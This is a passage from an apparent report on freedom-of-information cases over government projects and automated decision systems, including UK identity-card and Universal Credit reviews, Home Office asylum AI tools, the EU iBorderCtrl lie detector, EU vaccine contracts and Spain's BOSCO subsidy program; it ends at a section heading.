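A new panel heard the case and ordered disclosure again on 19 February 2009. It had better evidence than the previous panel, because reviews had continued for almost two years under the threat of release. According to the Information Tribunal's *Office of Government Commerce v Information Commissioner* (2009), the OGC's witnesses mostly accepted that reviewers worked much as they had before, and had noticed no decline in the quality of their reports. Only two of about 1,500 reviewers had said they wanted to stop. The panel called the risk that future interviewees would hold back "minimal".

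This is strong evidence against the prediction that the whole system would collapse. It is weaker evidence about frankness, because the OGC had not yet released the reports, and a reviewer can continue to take part while leaving out the most awkward finding. Comparing reports from before and after the 2007 order would have tested frankness more directly.

The panel also rejected the government's working assumption that reviews should normally stay private for about two years. It called the period arbitrary and noted that the first review was already about 18 months old when Dziecielewski asked for it. But it stressed that not every Gateway review should be disclosed, and described identity cards as an exceptional case. The Register's *Ruling* (2009) reported that the panel allowed the OGC to remove interviewees' names.

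The OGC published the reviews on 19 March 2009, more than four years after the request. They contained doubts but no scandal, as Stanley Burnton had said after reading them. The Register's *Cops wanted compulsory DNA cards* (2009) reports that the 2003 reviewers found opinion divided on whether biometrics would work, with little experience anywhere to draw on. They were also concerned that the departments with most to gain were less enthusiastic than expected. The 2004 reviewers were confident that the programme could succeed, but thought it needed much more work before it had a sound business case.

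The 2003 review had a red rating and the 2004 review an amber one. Red meant only that at least one recommendation needed immediate action, not that the project was failing. If the OGC had released the ratings alone, as Oaten requested, the public would have seen a red rating without the information needed to understand it. The reviews would have been most useful in 2005, when Parliament was debating the bill, but the OGC published them almost three years after the scheme became law.

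The OGC insisted that the case had not changed its general approach. In a statement published in Privacy Laws & Business' *PL&B FOI E-news, Issue 42*, it attributed the result to the exceptional public interest in identity cards and the age of the reports. But on 23 March the ICO ordered the Department of Health to release the withheld parts of a Gateway review of its electronic recruitment project, and in June the government published 31 reviews of the NHS computer programme after requests by the journalist Tony Collins. Holway (2009), in *OGC publishes Gateway Reviews on NHS IT Programme*, welcomed the release but questioned whether it added much, since observers had already guessed that reviewers had serious doubts about the project from the start.

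### Universal Credit

The next long dispute was over Universal Credit, which replaced several benefits with a single payment and depended on new software. On 1 March 2012 Collins asked the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) for a "project assessment review" that the Cabinet Office's Major Projects Authority had written the previous November. John Slater, an IT programme manager, asked for papers the department used to run the programme, including its risk register, issues register and schedule of milestones. According to the Rightsnet discussion thread *DWP have been told to release four internal documents about UC*, the risk register described possible problems, how likely and how damaging each was, and what the department planned to do about it.

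The department refused under section 36, which protects candid advice and discussion. On 12 June 2013 the ICO ordered it to release the Cabinet Office's review. In Slater's case, decided the same day, the ICO let it withhold the risk register but not the other two papers. The distinction has some logic, because the reviewers came from outside the department and had less reason to protect its reputation, whereas a manager who adds a risk to the department's own register may be admitting that their work could fail.

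The First-tier Tribunal was not persuaded by the distinction. In March 2014 it ordered the department to release all four documents with some names removed (Panopticon, *Universal Credit reports*, 2014). The Upper Tribunal allowed the department's appeal in 2015 and sent the case back to be reheard. According to the judgment, available on the legal database BAILII, an earlier review of the programme had been on the web all along, and the first panel had referred to it in its decision, apparently without seeing a copy. That review could have been a useful test, because the department's witnesses could have explained whether its publication had made anyone less candid.

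Christopher Knight, a barrister writing for Local Government Lawyer, thought the ruling gave public bodies slightly more support when they argued that disclosure would have a chilling effect. He also noted that tribunals had become sceptical of such arguments because authorities had repeatedly predicted disaster, yet government carried on after the information was released. That experience is a good reason to demand evidence, but it does not disprove the claim, because outsiders cannot see a warning that an official decided not to write down.

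On 11 March 2016 the First-tier Tribunal (2016) again ordered disclosure, including of the risk register, and the department began releasing the papers within weeks. Collins wrote on the website Campaign4Change that this was probably because Stephen Crabb, the new work and pensions secretary, would not agree to the cost of another appeal. Slater and Collins got the documents, but the only ruling in the case that later First-tier panels must follow is the one the department won.

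Publishing the reviews in 2012 could have let the public know more about the programme's troubles as they developed. *Universal Credit*, a feature that draws on the released reviews, reports that the government had spent £638 million on the programme's IT by the end of that year, including £441 million on design and development. Senior figures were still saying in public that it was on time and on budget. Collins argues that earlier disclosure might have restricted what ministers and press officers could claim. This seems right, and it suggests a reason for secrecy unrelated to protecting officials' frankness. A department that has promised success will want to keep its doubts private, even if every official would have expressed them knowing they would be published.

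The department kept resisting requests for later reviews, although the Commissioner ordered it to release them. It gave in on 8 March 2018, a month before a tribunal hearing. In a statement reproduced by the website Parallel Parliament (2018), the minister said there was no point in continuing because a parliamentary committee had already read the reviews and commented on them publicly. The minister called the release "exceptional", the word the OGC had used nine years earlier, but still argued that publishing such reviews would undermine the independent advice project leaders received, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP to publish key documents on Universal Credit*. HuffPost UK's *Revealed* published the reviews in full.

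Since 2018 the department has published the papers of the Universal Credit programme board twice a year, but only once they are two years old. DWP's *Revised UCPB Papers Publication Strategy* (2024) records that the department appealed to keep this delay after the Commissioner backed a request for earlier release. A two-year delay protects current discussions and still produces a useful historical record, but that record is far less useful for software, which a department may have replaced or used on hundreds of thousands of people by then.

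The Act lets a cabinet minister go further than an appeal and veto an order to release information held by central government. Collins noted in 2016 that two of the seven vetoes by then had concerned risk assessments.

### AI tools for asylum cases

The Home Office now uses two AI tools to help staff decide asylum claims. One summarises the transcript of an applicant's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more. The other answers questions about conditions in an applicant's home country by searching official policy notes. Both use OpenAI's GPT-4o model, according to *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026). The Home Office developed them with a company called Methods Analytics (Open Rights Group, *Automating the hostile environment*).

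The Home Office tested the AI tools between May and December 2024 and published a short account of the results on 29 April 2025. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compares staff who used each tool with staff who did not. The results were good on speed but more mixed on reliability.

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Cases logged, with and without the tool | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
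| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey replies used | 26 | 39 |
| Would keep using the tool | 65% | 54% |
| Main warning about reliability | Specialists removed 9% of summaries as inaccurate or incomplete | Nearly a fifth of queries did not get sufficient information and references |

The 23 minutes saved was a 32% reduction, which implies that staff normally took about 72 minutes to review a transcript. Staff recorded their own times, and the Home Office did not choose the offices to be representative. It also reported that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. That percentage matches six of the 26 people whose survey answers it used, so it is weak evidence of how the other users felt.

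The 9% figure is more important. Specialists checked every summary during the trial and removed the faulty ones before a caseworker saw them. The finding that the tool did not affect the quality of decisions therefore applies only to summaries that passed this check. If nobody checks summaries in advance now that the tool is in general use, caseworkers will have to catch the errors themselves. Alsherif and Deen say the Home Office doesn't require caseworkers to compare the output with the original transcript. During the trial, the summaries did not show where in the transcript each point came from.

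The published account omits how serious the errors were, how many summaries the 9% represented, and whether errors were more common for some languages. The Home Office found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality but had too few cases to test every group. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), a policy paper, argues that a model trained largely on English-language and Western material may misread interviews with people whose first language is not English. The Home Office could address that concern by publishing error rates for each language, if it has them.

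Requests for more detail have mostly failed. The Home Office refused to release the prompt, the model's standing instructions for writing a summary. It also refused to give Foxglove the equality impact assessment, according to Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire*, although it had publicly said the assessment showed it was meeting its legal duties. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), the minister Mike Tapp told Parliament on 20 April 2026 that the department had not confirmed whether it would publish the data protection assessments.

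On 8 June 2026, in case IC-451440-Z4C5, the ICO (2026) ruled that the Home Office could withhold requested information about the evaluation of the asylum pilots under sections 35 (policy-making) and 41 (confidences). The ICO's public summary does not give its reasons or name the person or company whose confidence was at stake, so it is hard to predict how widely the ruling will apply.

### When the evaluation informed a decision

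The section 35 part of the ruling depends on what still counted as policy-making when the Home Office refused the request. The policy search tool had been in full use since July 2025, but the summary tool did not fully launch until April 2026. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2025), the minister Alex Norris said on 25 November 2025 that the summary tool was at an advanced stage of development, with a full launch planned for the new year. Before the April launch, the Home Office could reasonably argue that ministers were still using the trial results to decide whether to go ahead. That argument would be much weaker for the search tool, or for either tool if the Home Office received a new request today.

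The first identity card tribunal would have had some sympathy with the argument that checking whether software works is not policy-making. It did not expect section 35 to cover every Gateway review, because reviews late in a project are mainly about putting a settled policy into practice. But it accepted that section 35 covered the identity card reviews, since they helped the government decide whether to have the scheme. A trial that informs the decision to launch an AI tool resembles those early reviews, but an accuracy check a year after launch does not.

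The Act also treats statistics differently from advice. Under section 35(2), once the government has made a policy decision, the statistics that informed it no longer count as relating to policy-making. Section 35(4) requires authorities to give particular weight to the public interest in releasing facts that inform a decision. If the policy decision was whether to launch the tools, the number of faulty summaries, the types of error and any breakdown by nationality should have fallen outside section 35 once the Home Office had made that decision. The department would then need a different exemption to withhold them. A new request for these figures alone would test the law better than another request for the whole evaluation.

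Such a request would also avoid most of the argument that disclosure makes officials less frank. An official may soften an opinion because the public might read it, but a specialist who counts 30 bad summaries has to report 30. The prospect of publicity could still lead managers to run a smaller trial or not to measure errors by nationality. The best protection against that is a duty to carry out the tests, because the department then can't avoid embarrassment by skipping them.

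In another Home Office case, in December 2025, the ICO (2025) let the department withhold every data protection impact assessment for its Strategic Facial Matching project under section 35. Data protection law requires organisations to write these assessments before they start using personal data in ways likely to put people at high risk. Officials must therefore describe the risks whether or not the public may read the assessment, although they could describe them less fully if it may. The ruling suggests that departments can keep AI and biometric projects private for as long as the ICO accepts that the policy behind them is unfinished, which could be a long time for a system that a department keeps extending.

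### Who supplied the information

Time does not weaken section 41 in the same way, and how it applies to the asylum evaluation depends largely on who gave the Home Office the information. The Cabinet Office agreed the evaluation's methods, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, but the Act does not let one government department use section 41 to protect another's confidential information.

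Methods Analytics is an obvious possible source of the information, since it may have given the Home Office technical reports or details of its design. Section 41 might also cover staff interviews given on a promise of confidentiality, though information that an authority's own employees supply in the course of their work does not normally count as "obtained" from someone else. Protecting a few interview transcripts would leave the test results open to a later request, but protecting a supplier's evaluation report could keep the results secret for years.

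The identity card and Universal Credit reviews did not raise this problem, because the government had produced them for itself and had to defend its refusals under exemptions with a public interest test. An evaluation of an AI system may be harder to obtain if a department hires a company to write it than if the department's own analysts do. But if the department owns the report and supplied the data, a requester can argue that little of the content is the company's secret.

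### Details that could help people avoid checks

Departments have a stronger case for secrecy when a document explains how they choose people to investigate. The Home Office uses an automated tool to decide which couples to investigate for a possible sham marriage, entered into to get round immigration rules. Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained an equality assessment through a freedom of information request, which showed that the tool flagged couples of some nationalities more often than others. The criteria have been harder to get. In 2022, the Commissioner let the Home Office withhold some information about how it decides which marriage referrals to investigate, because releasing it could harm crime prevention and immigration control. The ICO does not normally name complainants in its decisions, so this may not have been Public Law Project's request.

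The Home Office has since used that ruling to defend other refusals. In a later case about how it sorts immigration cases, the ICO noted that the department had cited the marriage decision as a similar example, but said earlier decisions were not binding. The comparison is reasonable if both requests are for the precise factors that trigger an investigation. It is less convincing for documents about staff training, error rates or the number of people wrongly flagged, because these would not show a couple how to pass.

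On 5 April 2022 Jake Hurfurt, a researcher at the campaign group Big Brother Watch, asked the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) for the data protection assessments of any profiling, machine learning or AI used by its Integrated Risk and Intelligence Service. The department first refused but released redacted copies after an internal review, according to Local Government Lawyer's *First Tier Tribunal scrutinises use of AI by DWP*. It withheld the rest under section 31, saying that disclosure would help people commit crime. The Information Commissioner agreed, and the First-tier Tribunal dismissed Hurfurt's appeal in *Jake Hurfurt v Information Commissioner & Anor*.

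Hurfurt still got more than the person who asked for the facial matching assessments, who received none. The choice of exemption probably explains much of the difference, because a department has to show harm under section 31 but not under section 35. Hurfurt's request also concerned a service that was already operating, so the department would have struggled to describe all of it as unfinished policy.

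A request can fail on cost grounds even after the requester has shown that a department holds more information than it admitted. In 2026 a tribunal considered a request about the algorithm that decides the order in which DWP moves people from older benefits to Universal Credit. The tribunal found that DWP held further information but that supplying it would exceed the cost limit, according to Solicitors Journal's *Lotz v Information Commissioner*.

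In December 2024 the Guardian reported on a fairness analysis that DWP had released to Public Law Project under freedom of information law. The analysis found statistically significant differences in how a DWP model that checks claims for Universal Credit advances treated people of different ages, nationalities, marital statuses and disabilities. The release shows that a department can disclose that its fraud model produces unequal results without revealing how to evade it.

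The harder question is whether the department should also have to say which groups the model flags most. Genuine claimants can't use this information to avoid a check, because they can't change their age or nationality to do so. But an organised gang that makes claims with stolen identities could choose identities from the groups the model flags least. This risk is plausible for benefit advances but much less so for marriages, where a couple has to appear in person. A department that cites the risk as a reason to withhold the results should have to show that gangs choose identities this way, and that knowing the broad results for each group would help them.

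## iBorderCtrl, the EU-funded lie detector for borders

The European Union gave about €4.5 million to iBorderCtrl, a project that ran from 2016 to 2019 to test software meant to detect lies from travellers' faces. Before their journey, travellers would answer an animated border guard's questions over a webcam. The software would look for "micro-expressions", tiny movements of the face, and give each person a risk score for a human guard to use at the border. Patrick Breyer, a German lawyer and Pirate Party politician, spent almost five years trying to get the project's documents. His case led to one of the most detailed rulings by an EU court on records about an AI system.

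The European Research Executive Agency (REA), which manages EU research grants, signed the grant agreement with a consortium that included companies and universities. On 5 November 2018 Breyer asked for the documents about the project's authorisation and the reports the consortium had written since. The agency gave its final answer on 17 January 2019. Of 15 reports, one was already public, the agency released parts of three, and it withheld the other 11 completely. In March Breyer, who joined the European Parliament later that year, took the case to the EU's General Court.

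### When commercial interests justify secrecy

The agency relied on Article 4(2) of the EU's access regulation, which protects commercial interests unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. It said competitors could copy the consortium's methods or anticipate its strategies and weak points when bidding against it. It also said disclosure could damage members' reputations and make it harder for them to attract investors.

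The EU General Court ruled on 15 December 2021. The official Italian text of the judgment, *Sentenza del Tribunale (Decima Sezione)* (2021), sets out a three-step test. An institution must decide whether the document falls within an exception, whether disclosure would specifically and actually harm the protected interest, and whether the exception covers the whole document. The risk must be real, not hypothetical, much as under the UK's *Hogan* test.

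The consortium had marked nearly all the reports confidential, and the grant agreement protected marked documents during the project and for four years afterwards. The court rejected the agency's argument that this was enough to keep them secret. It treated the label as a sign that the content might be sensitive, but held that the agency still had to read each document and decide which parts the exception covered.

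EU law lets institutions presume that certain classes of document are confidential without examining each one. The agency asked the court to recognise such a presumption for research papers, but the court left the question open because the agency had not relied on one when it refused Breyer's request. Another agency could still try this argument, and if it succeeded, requesters would lose the page-by-page examination that helped Breyer.

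Breyer's broader arguments failed. He said that universities have no commercial interests, but the court replied that they can. He also said that everyone, including competitors, should benefit from publicly funded research. The court replied that EU research rules give the results to the participants who produced them, and that this argument belonged in the weighing of the public interest.

### What the court opened

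The judges ordered the agency to give them full copies of the disputed reports, which they read without showing them to Breyer. They then went through the reports one by one.

| Report | The agency's decision | What it had no good reason to withhold | What it could withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics adviser's first report; ethics of profiling; legal and ethical review | Refused | EU border policy, summaries of the law, general questions about automated lie detection | How the legal and ethical concerns applied to the project's own tools |
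| Ethics adviser's appointment | Refused | The document, without personal data | Personal data, which Breyer had not asked for |
| Requirements analysis | Refused | National border procedures and most of the survey of existing technology | The system's design and the consortium's research methods |
| System architecture | Refused | General passages repeated from other reports | The technical design |
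| Data collection devices | Partly released | Descriptions of products on the market | Recommendations and the criteria for choosing between products |
| Two communication plans | Partly released | Plans to promote the project to people other than business partners | Plans for approaching business partners |
| Quality management plan | Refused | Nothing | Everything, including performance indicators |
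| Four progress and annual reports | Refused | Nothing | Everything |

Breyer won at least in part on nine of the 14 disputed reports, but he could have found much of the information elsewhere. The general legal and technical passages drew heavily on public sources, which was one of the court's reasons for opening them to the public. The agency had argued that compiling this material took expertise. The court accepted that a compilation can have commercial value, but only if it adds something, such as new scientific conclusions or a strategy that gives the company an advantage, and the agency had not shown that these passages did.

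The withheld parts would have been more useful in a debate about the software. The report on the ethics of profiling analysed false positives (honest people flagged as liars) and false negatives (liars the software missed), and described the project's risks and planned safeguards. The court treated this analysis as commercially sensitive because it referred to the consortium's techniques or would help competitors identify them. An error rate by itself would be very little help to a competitor trying to build the software, though the court may be right about some passages. It could have asked whether the agency could separate the figures from the technical explanation, as it did with the summaries of the law.

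Some of the court's reasoning should help people who request assessments of other AI systems, because a supplier would need a better argument than harm to its reputation to keep an ethics assessment secret. The agency feared that publishing the ethics reports would damage the consortium's reputation. The court replied that the project's public description already made clear that the software raised legal and ethical concerns, so the existence of those concerns was not a trade secret.

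The agency's refusal also misdescribed the document about the ethics adviser's appointment. It said the document contained ethical and legal assessments of the technology, but it contained the adviser's CV and a letter accepting the job, as the agency acknowledged in court. The agency then argued that disclosure would harm the adviser's independence and commercial interests. The court did not accept this, because the refusal had mentioned only the consortium members' interests.

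Breyer had removed the black bars from the agency's copy of one of the communication plans, published the full text on his website and sent it to the court. The judges criticised him for not waiting for their decision but still ruled on whether the agency should have released the text. Breyer said the hidden passages covered talks with public institutions and politicians to promote the project. The court found that the agency had not explained why this was more sensitive than similar material it had already released.

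The agency had also ignored Breyer's request for documents about the project's authorisation. It argued that he should have mentioned them again in his confirmatory application. The court annulled this part of the decision too, because he had never withdrawn the request. These documents were more likely than the consortium's reports to show why officials thought the project deserved public money.

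None of this directly led to the release of a document. The General Court can annul a refusal to disclose, but the institution must then make a new decision that follows the judgment. A UK tribunal can order disclosure itself.

### Why the public interest did not prevail

Where the court found that commercial interests protected part of a report, Breyer had to show an overriding public interest in releasing it. He mainly argued that people should be able to debate such technology before anyone uses it on travellers. By the time a finished system goes on sale, governments and companies have spent money on it and are less likely to abandon it.

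The General Court accepted that the public had an interest in the project but thought that publishing the results would satisfy that interest. It gave weight to iBorderCtrl still being at the research stage. *EU* (2021), a statement by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, objected that the court had not put public debate ahead of commercial interests from the beginning of such projects.

Patrick Breyer appealed, complaining in *Breyer appeals court ruling on secretive EU AI „video lie detector“ research* that the judgment gave the public access to general discussion of the technology's reliability, ethics and legality but kept the assessment of iBorderCtrl itself secret. He did not dispute that commercial interests covered the remaining material, so the appeal concerned only whether the public interest outweighed them.

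The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, dismissed the appeal on 7 September 2023. According to *Breyer Case*, a summary by the law firm De Bandt, the court agreed that there can be a genuine public interest in EU-funded research, but said that public funding is too general a reason to override commercial interests. It also accepted that publishing the results would meet the scientific, media and general interest in the project.

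The Court of Justice did find two errors in the General Court's judgment. The General Court had said that the public interest was protected partly because EU institutions and member states could ask for information about the results. But they have to keep that information confidential, so their access doesn't inform the public. The General Court had also relied on the consortium's duty to respect fundamental rights. The Court of Justice pointed out that having a duty doesn't prove compliance, so the duty can't justify refusing documents that would let people check.

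Neither error changed the outcome, because the General Court had given both reasons only for completeness. The second correction is still valuable, because an EU institution can no longer treat a company's promise to follow the law and its own ethical principles as a reason why nobody needs to see the evidence. Companies that sell AI to governments often make such promises. De Bandt calls the judgment a first step towards recognising an overriding public interest. That seems fair, though the judgment did not help Breyer.

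The argument for waiting has some merit. Early research reports can be wrong, and most research prototypes never become products. A company might not take part if it had to publish its designs halfway through a project. The General Court dismissed this fear because the access rules already protect legitimate secrets. The agency said that iBorderCtrl was not meant to produce a working system for real customers, which makes both the need for public debate and the predicted commercial harm less immediate.

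But the argument depends on the consortium eventually publishing what the public needs to know. EU research rules required members to publish their results as soon as possible, subject to their own "legitimate interests". Members could therefore withhold results later for much the same reason that the agency gave for refusing Breyer's request. The results they had to publish also need not include a frank legal assessment or an account of what went wrong.

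### What the public learned

Some evidence about the lie detector did come out during the project. *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing* (O'Shea, Crockett, Khan and colleagues, 2018) described an early test on about 30 volunteers who played honest or dishonest travellers. The software classified them correctly about three-quarters of the time.

That figure alone was enough to raise serious doubts. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 travellers are lying, and that the software correctly classifies 75% of liars and 75% of honest travellers. It would catch 75 liars but also flag 2,475 honest travellers, so about 97% of the people it flagged would be innocent. The agency could reasonably say that people could debate this without the secret reports, but they needed the reports to find out whether the consortium had recognised the problem, what it planned to do about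 it and whether later versions were better.

A journalist from The Intercept tried the system at the Serbian-Hungarian border in 2019 and answered all 16 questions honestly, but the software judged four of the answers false. The journalist got the results by requesting their own personal data under EU privacy law. Such a request is a useful alternative to a freedom of information request because companies must answer it too, but it reveals only what a system recorded about one person.

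The legal process was too slow to allow a debate while the system was being tested. The project's 36 months ended in August 2019, more than two years before the General Court ruled. The four years of extra confidentiality ended in August 2023, about a week before the Court of Justice dismissed the appeal. The courts were judging a refusal made in January 2019, so the passage of time did not help Breyer, though it should help anyone who asks now. The General Court noted that an agency must consider a new request in light of any change in the facts, and the agreement's confidentiality clause has since expired. The commercial exception could still apply, but the agency would have to explain what competitors could gain from a prototype designed in the late 2010s.

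### The Covid-19 vaccine contracts

The Commission did worse in a dispute over contracts it had signed itself. In 2020 and 2021 it agreed to buy Covid-19 vaccines from several drug companies. According to the Court of Justice of the EU (2024), about €2.7 billion was quickly made available for a firm order of more than a billion doses. Five Green members of the European Parliament, including Margrete Auken, and a group of private individuals, including Fabien Courtois, asked for the contracts, the names of the EU's negotiators and the negotiators' declarations that they had no conflict of interest. The members' political group, Greens/EFA (2024), complained that the Commission had released only heavily redacted contracts.

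On 17 July 2024 the General Court partly annulled the refusals in both cases, *Auken* and *Courtois*. One main issue was indemnification, the terms on which governments would reimburse companies that had to pay compensation for side effects. The Commission said disclosure would harm the companies' commercial interests, but the court found that it had not shown how. The companies' liability for defective products was already a matter of public law, and it was widely known that they were indemnified because they had developed the vaccines unusually fast.

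The negotiators' declarations raised a privacy question. EU data protection rules let an institution release personal data to someone who shows that they need it for a specific purpose in the public interest. Nobody can check a declaration of no conflict of interest if the name is blacked out. The applicants said they needed the names and roles for that check, and the court agreed.

The Commission kept other terms secret, including details of production sites and intellectual property. It claimed to have won on 90% of the points in dispute, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission criticised for insufficient publication of information on contracts*. That figure doesn't show how important each point was, and the indemnities and possible conflicts of interest were among the most controversial parts of the deals. The Commission also argued that it had to respect the contracts' legal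 requirements or risk damages claims at taxpayers' expense (Euronews, 2024). A buyer can reduce that risk by not promising more secrecy than the law allows.

The Commission appealed. On 11 June 2026 Athanasios Rantos, an advocate general who advises the Court of Justice on how to decide cases, recommended dismissing the appeal. He agreed that transparency about the negotiations "constitutes a specific purpose in the public interest", as quoted in Reuters' *Commission appeal in COVID vaccine contract case should be dismissed* (2026). His opinion does not bind the court, though judges often follow such advice. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

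### What this means for EU technology deals

The vaccine applicants got the indemnity terms because the Commission failed to show commercial harm, so they did not have to prove an overriding public interest. Someone denied access to an AI contract should therefore challenge the claim of harm, clause by clause, before arguing about the public interest.

If the Court of Justice follows Rantos, a requester should have a good chance of learning who negotiated an EU technology contract and whether they declared any interests. The terms on who pays if the software breaks the law should also be hard to keep secret. For example, if the Commission bought a chatbot and agreed to compensate the supplier if its answers infringed copyright, that clause would show what risk taxpayers had accepted but very little about how the model works. The supplier's technical design, and perhaps the detailed results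 of its own tests, would be much better protected.

A later case, T-623/22, is a closer guide to requests for those tests. The General Court let the European Medicines Agency withhold technical information about a vaccine's quality. Chambers' *EU General Court technical vaccine data does not have to be disclosed* explains that the information involved new technology and was commercially sensitive. The applicant cited vaccine safety, which is a public concern, but did not show why the material the agency had already released was not enough. An appeal is pending as case C-38/26 P.

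Requesters therefore have the difficult task of saying exactly what a document would add without having read it. They can partly solve this by comparing what is public with what an upcoming decision requires. If the Commission were deciding whether to buy a border system, a requester could ask for its error rates by nationality and show that no such figures had been published. That request would be stronger than Breyer's general appeal to democratic debate, and the figures would be easier to separate from the technical design.

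An overriding public interest can justify disclosure. In March 2024 the Court of Justice set aside a ruling that had let the Commission withhold technical standards for toy safety, as Agence Europe's *European harmonised technical standards on toy safety must be accessible to public* reported. Private bodies owned the standards and sold copies, but the standards formed part of EU law, and the court held that people must be able to read the law that applies to them. An ethics report on a prototype has no such legal force, though a document that sets the rules for approving an AI system might. The argument for disclosure also becomes stronger once officials use a system to decide people's rights, as Spain's Supreme Court accepted when it ordered access to the source code of a program for energy subsidies.

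Other EU laws can make disclosure harder. The General Court read the access regulation together with the confidentiality rules for EU research, and would probably treat the confidentiality rules in the EU's AI Act the same way. Neither law automatically overrides the other, so an institution could not refuse a request merely by citing a duty of confidentiality, but it would take that duty into account when deciding whether disclosure would cause harm.

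Requesters can also ask for the informal messages behind a deal. The New York Times requested text messages between Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and Pfizer's chief executive from when the EU was buying vaccines. The Commission refused the request, saying it did not hold the messages. In May 2025 the General Court annulled the refusal because the Commission had not plausibly explained why it could not find the messages or whether they had been deleted. An institution that said it did not hold requested texts between its officials and an AI company would also have to give a plausible explanation.

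## BOSCO, the Spanish program that decides who gets an energy subsidy

On 11 September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to hand over the source code of BOSCO, a program that decides who gets a discount on electricity bills. Source code is the set of instructions that programmers write for a computer. Civio, a Madrid foundation that investigates public bodies, had asked for the code almost exactly seven years earlier. Unlike the EU's experimental lie detector, BOSCO was already deciding real people's applications.

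### How BOSCO decides

The discount cuts the energy part of a vulnerable household's bill by 35%, or by 50% if the household's income is especially low. Most applicants must have an income below a limit that depends on household size and rises for circumstances such as disability. Some groups qualify whatever their income, including large families and pensioners on the minimum pension.

People apply to an electricity supplier for the subsidy, and the supplier enters their details into BOSCO. The program checks government records and reports that the applicant meets the requirements, that they don't, or that it could not check. According to the Spanish Supreme Court's judgment, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), the supplier has to follow the result. The supplier doesn't see the records, which protects applicants' privacy, but rejected applicants aren't told which requirement they failed.

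In 2018 existing recipients had to apply again under stricter rules. *The social value of the freedom to study source code* (Free Software Foundation Europe, 2026) reports that nearly 1.5 million beneficiaries were approved, down from 2.4 million under the old scheme. An estimated 4.5 million people met the criteria. Many of them may never have applied, so the gap doesn't measure BOSCO's mistakes. But several rejected applicants told Civio they suspected the program had assessed them wrongly. One was a retired widow who qualified even if her income was over the usual limit.

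On 17 September 2018 Civio asked the energy ministry for BOSCO's technical specification, the results of tests checking that the program met its specification, the source code of the version in use, and anything else that explained how the program worked.

### A partial win and two defeats

The ministry did not reply, according to the Council of Transparency and Good Governance's *128. Source code of the telematic application of the social bond*. Civio complained to the council, which rules on refusals much as the UK's Information Commissioner does. The ministry then argued that releasing the code would threaten security, that software was not "information" under the transparency law, and that others could use the code to copy the program.

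On 18 February 2019 the council ordered the ministry to release everything except the code. It rejected the security argument because the ministry had barely explained it. It let the ministry withhold the code because copyright protects a program's text much as it protects a book, but found that copyright did not cover the specification or the test results. In the passages of the decision that the Supreme Court quotes, the council doesn't weigh the copyright against the public interest in releasing the code, although the law requires it to.

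The ministry released two documents, one describing what BOSCO did and how, and the other listing the situations an applicant could be in and the program's response to each. Civio has published both. It found significant errors in BOSCO in 2019, according to its paper *Towards transparency of automated decisions*. In court, Civio said that the program denied the discount to widows and asked large families for a form of consent that the law did not require. Civio found these errors without the code, but wanted the code to check for others.

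It sued and lost twice. In December 2021 a central administrative court held that an official body made the decision and BOSCO was only a tool, so a rejected applicant could challenge the result without seeing the code. The court thought the two documents already showed how the program worked. It added that when BOSCO lacked the data for a check, the applicant could supply the missing papers. (The ministerial order on BOSCO, as the Supreme Court quotes it, tells suppliers to reject the application in that situation and give the reason.)

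The National Court dismissed Civio's appeal in April 2024 and ordered it to pay costs. The court considered copyright a sufficient reason for refusal, but also accepted a senior government IT official's report on the danger of attacks. Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) highlights the report's claims that attackers could reach tax data and use government computers to mine cryptocurrency. A successful break-in could lead to either, but the parts of the report the courts quoted identify no particular weakness in BOSCO that would make a break-in likely.

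By then the transparency council had changed its mind. It had upheld two complaints about access to algorithms as early as 2016, according to a 2025 report by Madrid's city government, and it ruled in favour of access in further cases in 2024. It withdrew from the Supreme Court case, leaving the Spanish government to defend the refusal alone.

### The copyright objection

Spanish copyright law does not protect legislation or official decisions. Civio argued that this exclusion covered BOSCO's code because the code translated the subsidy rules into a programming language. The Supreme Court disagreed on the grounds that BOSCO applies the rules but is not itself a rule. Civio accepted at the hearing in July 2025 that copyright applied.

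The Tribunal Supremo held that the risk of someone using the code without permission was not enough to justify refusing access. Under Spain's transparency law, a limit on access must be justified and proportionate, and the authority must consider whether a greater public or private interest favours release.

The court also reasoned that copyright exists to reward creators and let them recover what they have spent, whereas the state had created BOSCO to carry out a public duty, not to compete in a market. It therefore gave the state's copyright less weight than it might have given a company's.

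The court suggested that the ministry could limit the remaining risk by forbidding Civio to distribute the code or use it for anything else, asking it to sign an undertaking, or imposing a duty of confidentiality. The order to release the code includes none of these conditions, so the parties could still argue about them. If the ministry imposed them all, Civio could presumably report the errors it found, but other programmers could not read the code to check Civio's work.

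### The security objection

The Supreme Court had to accept the lower courts' finding of fact that releasing the code would create security risks, but it could decide whether those risks justified withholding the code. It criticised the National Court for never weighing the risks against the public interest.

The government had relied partly on a report from the National Cryptologic Centre, a state computer security body, which concluded that revealing source code makes the weaknesses of "any" program more serious. The court objected that if a risk common to all programs were enough to justify secrecy, no authority would ever have to release source code, and the law's conditional limit on access would become absolute.

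The court also pointed out that the code contained no personal data about applicants. An attacker might use a flaw in the code to reach such data, but the court thought the government had not described that risk well enough. It added that any risk was confined to one narrow system, which the government's lawyer had called merely auxiliary.

Publishing code can also make a program safer, because officials take more care when they expect outsiders to read it, and those outsiders may find flaws that officials missed. The court's example was Radar COVID, Spain's contact-tracing app, whose code the government published. The comparison is useful, but developers of such apps could prepare for publication because European data protection authorities had recommended it in April 2020. BOSCO's developers probably never expected outside readers, and releasing old code could expose flaws before anyone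 had time to fix them. That risk justifies a security check and a short delay before release, but not permanent secrecy.

This argument is also somewhat at odds with the court's suggestions on copyright. Outside scrutiny improves security most when many people can read the code, but a confidentiality agreement might let only Civio read it.

### Why an explanation was not enough

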